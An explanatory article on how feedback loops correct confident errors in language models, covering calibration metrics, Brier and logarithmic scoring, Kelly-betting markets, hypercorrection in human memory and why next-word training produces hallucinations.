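# Feedback mechanisms that correct confident errors in trained language models

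## Confident errors and the parts of a feedback loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek answer questions this way, and a false answer can be worded exactly like a true one. A *confident error* is a wrong answer given with high probability, high stated confidence or an unhedged tone. Developers have several ways to penalise or correct such errors. Some work during training and others only while the model is answering, and they check the answer against different things.

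In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood like this a *hallucination*. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving the term for confident errors, since they regard a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis.

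### Three senses of "confident"

The birthday answer was confident in tone, since it was a bare date with no expression of doubt, and the prompt had left the model free not to answer. The model most likely did not put most of its probability on one date, because three attempts would then rarely have given three different dates. Nobody asked the model to state how sure it was as a number.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured all three separately in 80 models. For the probability a model gives its own words, they multiplied the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and took the nth root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. (Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36, or 0.6.) For stated confidence, they prompted the model to write a number next to its answer. For tone, they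 had another model judge how sure the answer sounds from words like "probably" and "might". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) had already distinguished a probability stated in words from one calculated from the tokens.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models a hard exam with ten options per question. The models got 16–29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they assigned to the same answers. On easier exams the two measures were about equally well calibrated, so the gap depends on the task as well as the model.

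Much larger models also state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six frontier models search a folder of financial documents. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. The grader had marked some correct answers wrong, and under a provisional regrading the share fell to about half.

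Tone is tied even more loosely to a model's certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements and explain each verdict. They then compared how assertive each explanation sounded with the model's stated confidence, which they had adjusted to match accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.3. They also report a correlation of 0.05, but for that sample they had deliberately produced more and less assertive versions of each explanation, which would by itself weaken the correlation. The comparison did not include token probabilities.

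A model might use hedges consistently, even if it doesn't use them as people do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models by checking how often repeated answers to a question contradicted each other. The same phrase went with different levels of consistency on different tasks. The ranking of phrases was more stable, though for several models much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Tao and colleagues, however, found that tone tracked accuracy better than either of the other measures. Both results can be right, because Tao and colleagues used a single exam and a prompt that called for expressions of uncertainty, and a word that is informative there may not mean the same thing elsewhere.

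Token probability depends on the text before an answer as well as the answer itself, so it is not necessarily a better measure of what the model believes than the other two. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Any claim that a model "knew" it was wrong should therefore include the measurement that supports it.

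### How developers make a model

Training begins with random *weights*, the numbers inside the model (often many billions) that determine which probabilities it gives. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first stage, *pretraining*, in which developers feed in large collections of text and adjust the weights so that the model predicts each next token. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. It might respond to a question by writing more questions.

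Developers next fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. Training on human preferences usually follows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how this works. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and *reinforcement learning* (RL) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of commercial systems rarely do this in a single pass, since they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

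The newest large stage of training is RL on checkable answers, where a program checks whether the final result is right. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called it the major addition of 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, reports using about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some rewards from checks and some from a judging model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference training altogether for models meant for reasoning or tool use. The same book points out that RL can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, so a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it.

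After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Cost is one reason, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stresses that changing them would also cast doubt on the benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, which all refer to one particular set of weights.

### Scoring confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 70%, 70% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bands by confidence, commonly ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

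ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

On *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions native to many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was still 34 percentage points, where zero is perfect.

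As Yona and colleagues point out, a model can have a perfect ECE even when its confidence is useless for telling which answers are wrong. This happens if it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem. Let p be the stated probability that the answer is right. The *Brier score* is (p − 1)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong. The *logarithmic score*, written as a penalty, is −ln p if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. For both, lower is better.

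| Stated confidence | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if wrong | Brier, if right | Logarithmic, if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer given with 99% confidence a bit under three times as much as one given with 60% confidence, and the logarithmic score penalizes it five times as much. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit, reaching 9.2 at 99.99% confidence and infinity at 100%.

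Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the true belief is q and the stated number is p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. Someone who is 60% sure and writes 60% expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. Writing 99% instead raises that to 0.39 and raises the expected logarithmic penalty from 0.67 to 1.85.

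In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The forecasts still held some information. When a conjecture the model settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

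A forecaster who gets fewer answers right can also score almost as well as a more accurate one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 83% right and a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than someone who picks among the four options at random and states 25% confidence each time.

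### The four parts of a feedback loop

Correcting an error requires a feedback loop, which has four parts: an output, a comparison of that output with something taken as true, a signal that carries the result, and a change in whatever produced the output. Without that change, the error is measured but not corrected. In a heated room, the output is the temperature, the thermostat compares it with the setting, the difference is the signal, and the change is the boiler turning on or off.

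Producing an output is not enough to start a feedback loop. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study of older chatbots in which Google's Gemini had to identify 20 drawings. It predicted it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. That higher estimate shows no sign that Gemini's answers had been compared with the correct ones.

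The stages of training each contain a full loop. What happens after release usually contains a shorter one.

| Stage | Output | Compared with | Signal | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | Probabilities for the next token | The token that actually follows in the text | Training loss | Weights |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Probabilities for each token of a reply | A model answer | Training loss | Weights |
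| Preference training | A whole answer | A reward model's prediction of what people prefer | Reward | Weights |
| RL on checkable answers | A whole answer | A test or a known result | Reward | Weights |
| Use after release | A draft answer | A document, a failed test, a user's objection | More text in the prompt | The present answer |

The definition says "taken as true" because what a loop treats as true may be wrong. For example, a thermostat whose thermometer reads five degrees too high will keep the room too cold. Similarly, training with a reward model that favours persuasive falsehoods leads a language model to produce more of them. The comparison may also ignore confidence. A checker that awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one gives the same score to a careful, hedged mistake and a wild guess that turns out wrong. Penalties for wrong answers are one attempt to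 change this.

The last column marks the most important practical difference, which is whether a correction carries over to later conversations. If a user pastes Kalai's real birthday into the chat, the model's next reply will probably be right, but the next user will get another guess because the correction exists only in the first chat. A change to the weights reaches every later user, but it can also disrupt answers that were already correct. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests an intermediate arrangement, in which agents' weights stay frozen but feedback from earlier tasks remains available to them. Such a system can avoid repeating a mistake if the stored feedback reaches the model when the same question comes up.

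### Two meanings of loss

In machine learning, the training *loss* on an example is a number that measures how badly the model predicted that example, not something the model has lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this number, which has no further use once the adjustment is done.

Outside machine learning, a loss is something of value, such as money, standing or influence, that an agent forfeits because it was wrong. A trader who loses a large bet has less to bet with the next day. Kalai and colleagues draw a related contrast between people, who learn the value of expressing uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks", and language models, whose developers mostly use tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

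When a model and a person work together, the person bears the loss from an error. Sánchez describes an analyst's signature as a bet and writes that "The model is not a party to the wager." While Sánchez was preparing the paper on financial documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 supplied accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the paper, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the sources. An analyst who had signed off on those claims would have had to answer for them.

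A training loss can penalize wrong answers more heavily when the model is more confident in them, as the logarithmic score does. Whether this is enough to correct confident errors depends on what else makes people and markets correct themselves after suffering losses, and on how much of that can be reproduced by adjusting weights alone.

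## How being wrong is punished in markets and corrected in people

A trader's loss on a bad bet depends on the size of the stake, which may not reflect how confident the trader was. Under one well-known betting rule, however, the trader's belief determines the stake, and the money that changes hands exactly matches the logarithmic score.

### Betting by the Kelly rule

A prediction market sells shares in events. Suppose a share costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, while the opposite share costs 1 − m and pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that the event has probability p, and that p is higher than m, expects to profit on every share. Spending everything would maximise the expected profit, but a single failure would then wipe them out. The *Kelly rule* instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. The bettor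 stakes this fraction of their wealth:

f = (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, they stake (m − p) ÷ m on the opposite share.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived what this does to a bettor's wealth, w. A stake of fw buys fw/m shares. If the event happens, each share pays $1, and the bettor has

w − fw + fw/m = w × p/m

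If the event fails, the stake is gone, and the bettor has

w − fw = w × (1 − p)/(1 − m)

The same two formulas hold for someone on the other side of the bet. Either way, the multiplier is the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the market price. The price settles where the two sides buy equal numbers of shares, which happens when m equals the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

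These multipliers are the same as those in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs from evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides by the average probability of the observation across all hypotheses, weighted by how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. In the market, each bettor corresponds to a hypothesis, and the bettor's share of the total wealth corresponds to that hypothesis's probability.

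Suppose Ann and Ben each hold half of the money in a market. Ann believes the event has a probability of 0.9 and Ben believes it has a probability of 0.6, so the price is 0.75.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wealth before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stake | 0.3 on the event | 0.1 against it |
| Shares bought | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wealth if the event happens | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wealth if it fails | 0.2 | 0.8 |

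If the event fails, Ann's multiplier is 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, and Ben's is 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. Ben ends up with four times as much as Ann. On the logarithmic score, Ann loses −ln 0.1, or 2.303, and Ben loses −ln 0.4, or 0.916. The difference is 1.386, and e raised to that power is 4. Since they began with equal wealth, the ratio of their final wealth is the exponential of the difference in their scores.

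The penalty rises steeply with confidence. If Ann had been 99% sure, the failure would have left her with 0.024 instead of 0.2. If she had been 100% sure, she would have staked everything and had nothing left to bet. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, note that any strategy that gives no weight to a possible outcome can lose everything this way, because wealth multiplied by zero can never recover.

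Neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind, but the price of the next bet on the same kind of event has changed to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.66. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, each with a random, fixed belief about an event's probability. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the wealthiest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds. The whole distribution of wealth matched the one Bayes' rule gives for ten successes in 15 trials.

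They also proved a bound that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. The market's total logarithmic penalty exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the bound is about 4.6, however many rounds they play. The proof assumes that everyone follows the Kelly rule and ignores their own effect on the price.

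A bettor can also stake less than the rule prescribes. Staking half the Kelly amount is the same as following the full rule with a belief halfway between one's own and the market's, and staking nothing is the same as accepting the market's probability. If Ann had staked half, the price would have been 0.70, and she would have kept a third of the total wealth after the failure instead of a fifth. But when all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth remained more evenly spread and the price kept moving with recent results instead of settling. Staking less protects the individual bettor but slows the transfer of money that makes the price accurate.

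### The market selection hypothesis

Economists have long argued that something similar happens in financial markets generally. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money to traders with accurate ones, until prices reflect only the accurate beliefs. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) traces the idea to Milton Friedman, but *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) calls it an old Chicago School argument and says the usual attribution to Friedman is incorrect.

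Modern versions measure how wrong a belief is by its *relative entropy*, which is the extra logarithmic penalty it costs per round, on average, compared with knowing the true probability. For an event with true probability q and a trader who believes p, it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Relative entropy is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Easley and colleagues show that if two traders each stick to one belief and bet accordingly, the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth grows each round, on average over the long run, by the difference between their relative entropies. Suppose the true probability in Ann and Ben's market is 0.6. Ben's relative entropy is then zero and Ann's is 0.31, so Ben's wealth relative to Ann's typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 per round, or about 22 over ten rounds.

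Market selection works only on the beliefs that traders bring to the market. If the true probability were 0.8, Ann's relative entropy would be 0.04 and Ben's 0.09. Ann would end up with nearly all the money, and the price would approach 0.9, even though the original price of 0.75 was closer to the truth. Blume and Easley point out in *The Market Organism* that in their own model, the price converges in the long run to the belief of the trader closest to the truth, even if that belief is wrong.

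Traders can also learn. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved a version of the hypothesis that allows for learning in *complete* markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. All else equal, these markets favour traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs do not exclude the truth. Among such traders, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage because they learn faster.

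### Why wrong traders survive

Even where selection eventually works, it can be very slow. Relative entropy shrinks with the square of the error, so a trader who is slightly wrong loses ground very slowly. If the true probability is 0.5, a trader who believes 0.6 typically sees their wealth halve relative to an accurate rival's in about 34 rounds. For a trader who believes 0.51, it takes about 3,500. Easley and colleagues simulated a trader who settled quickly on a probability of 0.8 when the truth was 0.7, competing against a slower learner who eventually found the right value. The mistaken trader held at least half the money for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which modelled investors with wrong beliefs about economic growth, also found selection "excessively slow" when it used realistic values.

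Wealth also depends on things other than accuracy, such as how much people save. In *The Market Organism*'s model, a trader's prospects depend on the logarithm of the share of wealth they reinvest each period, minus their relative entropy. If the true probability is 0.6, someone who believes 0.73 and reinvests 99% will eventually outlast someone who is exactly right but reinvests 95%. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley show that the hypothesis can fail altogether when markets are incomplete. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic trader comes to dominate the market by saving too much.

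Muraviev's traders all see a public signal about economic growth, but some trust it too much and others too little. Those who trust it too much can be driven out of the market, and the one who survives can be a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise.

New entrants are a further problem. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, modelled a market in which traders die and newcomers with random beliefs replace them. The traders bet on a signal whose true probability is the plain average of everyone's beliefs, while the price is an average weighted by wealth. In a simulation of a million traders over 300 years, the price was within 1% of the true probability much of the time but occasionally off by more than 15%. The richest traders at any moment were those whose bold bets had won, and the more accurate ones tended to die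 before they could profit from their accuracy.

Luck matters in Ann and Ben's market too. If the true probability is 0.6, the event will happen three times in a row about one time in five. Ann would then hold 77% of the money, and the price would be 0.83, even though Ben was exactly right. In a market of two people who live forever, this eventually reverses. But Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that markets with a continuum of traders can permanently favour lucky traders with wrong beliefs over skilled ones. Prices in that model are still efficient, so an accurate price does not prove that the traders who got rich had accurate beliefs.

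Concentrating wealth in the hands of those who have been right can also make a market slow to adjust when the world changes. Easley and colleagues show the same slowness in a single Bayesian learner, which takes a long time to abandon a hypothesis once it is nearly certain of it. By the same arithmetic, the Kelly bettors whose beliefs fit the new conditions may have almost no money left when those conditions arrive. Easley and colleagues propose adding a little weight back to every hypothesis after each round, which keeps discredited ones in consideration in case they become true.

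All these results come from models. In *Do Day Traders Rationally Learn About Their Ability*, Barber, Lee and colleagues examined the trading records of actual people in Taiwan between 1992 and 2006. Unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit, but day traders lost money overall, and more than half of all day trading came from people with considerable experience and a history of losses. If people can top up their accounts with money from outside the market, such as a salary, a loss need not reduce their influence for long.

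### Confident errors in human memory

Unlike Kelly bettors, who lose money on wrong beliefs but don't revise them, people answering quiz questions can correct their beliefs without losing money. When people see the right answer after giving a wrong one, they are more likely to remember the correction if they had been confident in the wrong answer. Psychologists call this *hypercorrection*. It is a little surprising, since one might expect firmly held beliefs to be harder to change.

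Earlier studies of the effect always used true feedback. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, asked whether the effect depended on this. They ran five experiments with students at Columbia University. The students typed answers to general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each answer, a word appeared in red for two seconds, and the student had to learn it. Later the students saw the questions again and tried to recall the red words. Finally, they tried to give the correct answers to the questions.

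In the last three experiments, the red word was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one, regardless of whether the student had been right. Metcalfe and Eich measured hypercorrection with gamma, a statistic that compares pairs of a student's errors in which the student later recalled the red word for one error and forgot it for the other. Gamma is the proportion of these pairs in which the recalled word followed the more confident error, minus the proportion in which it followed the less confident one.

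| First answer | Red word | Gamma | Red words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 0.32 | 56% |
| Wrong | False | 0.21 | 53% |
| Right | False | −0.06 | 66% |

A gamma of 0.32 means that the recalled word followed the more confident error in 66% of pairs, and 0.21 means about 60%. The effect was somewhat weaker with false feedback but appeared in all three experiments. Students who had been confidently wrong were thus especially likely to remember a second wrong answer, while higher confidence in a right answer did not make them more likely to remember a false word.

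Metcalfe and Eich illustrate a possible reason with a question about the largest US state east of the Mississippi. The answer is Georgia. Someone who knows this also knows that Texas is too far west, so they won't believe a claim that the answer is Texas. Someone who answered "Minnesota" is probably unsure where the river runs. They know that Texas is very large, and nothing else they know rules it out.

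The final test is more informative about belief, because students can remember a red word without believing it. In the largest experiment, students who had first been right gave the right answer 95% of the time after true feedback and 87% after false feedback. Students who had first been wrong gave the right answer 42% of the time after true feedback and 3% after false feedback. In another experiment, students learned immediately which red words were false and what the right answers were, and the false words then did no measurable harm to initially right answers.

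Doubt about the feedback also weakened the effect of true corrections. In the three experiments where students did not know which red words to trust, gamma on the final test was 0.10 or less for errors followed by the right answer. In the two where they did know, gamma was 0.25 and 0.35. Corrections apparently last better when people have reason to trust the source.

The students received course credit for taking part, so they lost nothing by being wrong. People can therefore correct confident errors more often than other errors even when being wrong loses them no money or standing. Confidence itself may not cause the difference. People tend to be more confident about subjects they know well, and existing knowledge makes a new answer easier to remember. Metcalfe and Eich doubt that this fully explains the difference, because it should have produced the same pattern when students were right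 and the feedback was false.

### Weather forecasters

Rain forecasters get feedback that neither quiz-takers nor most investors receive. They state a probability, learn within a day or so whether it rained, and repeat this all year. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

In a classic 1977 study, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain corresponded closely to how often it rained. This shows that people can put reliable numbers on their uncertainty when they get prompt results in the same units as their predictions. It does not isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters also have good data and a well-understood problem. Forecasters who are badly wrong about Tuesday usually still issue Wednesday's forecast, so their calibration does not depend on each mistake reducing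 their influence.

### Five properties of an effective loss

A loss helps correct confident errors more when it grows with confidence, depends on the outcome rather than on someone's opinion of the answer, falls on whoever erred and reduces their influence, comes soon and often, and lets anyone who doesn't know stay out. Only the idealised Kelly market has all five properties, and even there losses come soon and often only if the chosen events settle quickly.

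| Property | Kelly market | Ordinary financial markets | Quiz with feedback | Rain forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with confidence | Yes, without limit | Only if stakes reflect confidence | No penalty, but correction grows | Yes, up to the Brier maximum |
| Set by the outcome | Yes | Partly | No, by the experimenter | Yes |
| Reduces the influence of whoever erred | Yes | Often slowly | No | Not automatically |
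| Soon and often | If events settle quickly | Varies | Soon, but once per question | Yes |
| Staying out allowed | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly |

Financial markets score only "partly" on outcomes because a trader can profit by selling to someone else before the truth is known. The trader's profit then depends on what other people will believe, as in Bouchaud and Farmer's model, where opinion determines the event itself. In the quiz, the experimenter decided what counted as correct, and the students learned false corrections nearly as readily as true ones. The benefit of correcting confident errors more strongly therefore depends on how reliable the source of the correction is.

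Rain forecasters have to publish something every day, but one who knows nothing special about tomorrow can still stay out by stating how often it rains at that time of year. This is much like a Kelly bettor agreeing with the market price and so betting nothing. Neither adds information or takes extra risk. Staying out this way is harder when the only choices are a definite answer and silence.

Loss of influence is the hardest property of markets to reproduce in a language model. A market can correct its price without changing anyone's mind, because traders who were wrong lose money to traders who were right. A single model has no other traders to take over its influence, so training has to shift probability among its possible answers. The logarithmic score can also drive that shift, as it does in next-word training, but there it scores predictions of text instead of predictions of an event.

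## What the next-word training loss does and does not punish

The training loss at each position in a text, called the *cross-entropy loss*, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. It is the logarithmic score applied to text, so it has no upper limit.

### From the loss to the weights

The model first computes a score z for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities, so that token i gets

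pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The *gradient* on a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises, and training moves the score in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, the gradient is p − 1 for the token that actually came next and p for every other token.

| Probability given to the actual token | Loss | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
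| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −0.9999 |

From the second row to the third, the loss doubles but the gradient hardly changes. The slope of the loss with respect to the probability is −1/p, which grows in magnitude without limit as p shrinks. But raising a token's score changes its probability at the rate p(1 − p), which shrinks along with p. The product of the two is p − 1, which never goes below −1. A model that was nearly certain and wrong therefore gets only a limited correction from each example and may need many examples to change its prediction, whereas a Kelly bettor who was certain and wrong loses everything in one round.

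The gradient is still largest for confident errors. If the model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that token's score is 0.98. If it spreads the same probability evenly over 98 wrong tokens, the gradient on each token's score is only 0.01.

### The text is the standard

The loss compares the model's predictions with the text, which may be false. Suppose that 70% of the passages containing a certain sentence complete it correctly and 30% repeat a popular mistake, with nothing in the context to tell them apart. The average gradient is zero when the model gives the two completions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average loss is then 0.61. A model that gave the correct completion a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39, so training would make the mistake more probable again.

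Models can produce falsehoods even when their training text contains no mistakes. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. It minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates an equal probability, for a loss of 5.90. Putting 99% on one arbitrary date would raise the expected loss to about 10.5, so in this case the training loss strongly discourages false certainty. But when a user asks for the birthday, the program picks one date and states it plainly, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The answer sounds confident even though the model gave that date a low probability. The same was probably true of the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. A model rarely writes "I don't know" because in the training text a date nearly always follows the words "her birthday is".

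A model may not learn much from seeing a fact once. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through its training and found that how often a fact appeared strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training text of small, 360-million-parameter models to control the number of exposures. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Larger models may need fewer exposures. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier experiments which found that each exposure adds a little knowledge, that this knowledge fades unless the fact comes up again, and that varied wording helps more than repeating one sentence.

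A falling loss does not guarantee that a model is learning more facts. In an experiment from *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same documents for 100 passes. The loss fell and then flattened, but recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Developers rarely repeat text this often, so the experiment shows only that recall can collapse without the loss rising.

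### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained in this way should be expected to make errors even if its training text contains none. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and compare writing with an easier task, which is to answer the question "Is this statement valid?" Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can be made to take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem says that

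error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of the source text that does.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above the threshold 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, they make up at least a tenth of its output. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the source text, then a tenth of its output, give or take δ, must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that, and the rest are errors. The factor of two arises because each kind of failure counts for only half of the test.

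For the unknown birthday, there are 364 errors and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every answer and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that at least 99.5% of the model's answers will be errors, and the true figure is 99.7%.

### Facts that appear once

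Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from the training text using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should be about people whose birthdays are not in that text. A base model can only guess at these, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

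A model with perfect memory would get all the once-seen birthdays right and still make errors on the unseen ones, so the theorem does not imply that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong. Real models also forget facts they have seen once, which adds to the errors.

The full statement subtracts several terms from the once-seen share, s. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

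where N is the number of training examples. When s is 20% and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and 100 million guarantee 18%. The familiar "20% once-seen, 20% wrong" is therefore a rule for very large collections. It can't be improved much, since the paper also describes a method whose error rate is close to s.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records and varied the share, s, that appeared only once. As s rose from zero to 100%, the share of the models' output that was false rose from about zero to about 50%. That is about half the increase one might expect from s alone, but the mismatch between the models and the data, which the theorem subtracts from s, also rose.

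Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text breaks both assumptions, which should make errors more common. They also assume that facts are independent, but errors can be less common when facts are related. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen, so the share of facts seen only once in training is a poor guide to its arithmetic. The result also doesn't apply directly when users ask about different things from those the training text covers.

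Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 version has no independent notion of truth. In that version, a statement counts as a fact if the source could have produced it, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact.

### Why a finished model should depart from the text

The bound allows a model to avoid errors if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that an error-free model must have a large δ.

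Next-word training tends to push δ towards zero. Suppose we multiply all the model's probabilities above the threshold by some factor and rescale the total to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss, and training will tend to find it. Teaching a model to admit ignorance more often than its sources do therefore takes a different signal, such as fine-tuning on examples or a test that penalises wrong answers.

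Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ "calibrated", meaning that its output matches its training text in one respect. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. The program with the database could be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense by stating 100% confidence in each answer it gives. A developer can therefore make a model depart from its training text without making its confidence less reliable.

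Das and Srivastava proved, under the assumptions of the 2023 version, that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it matches the text. Training on more data does not solve this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

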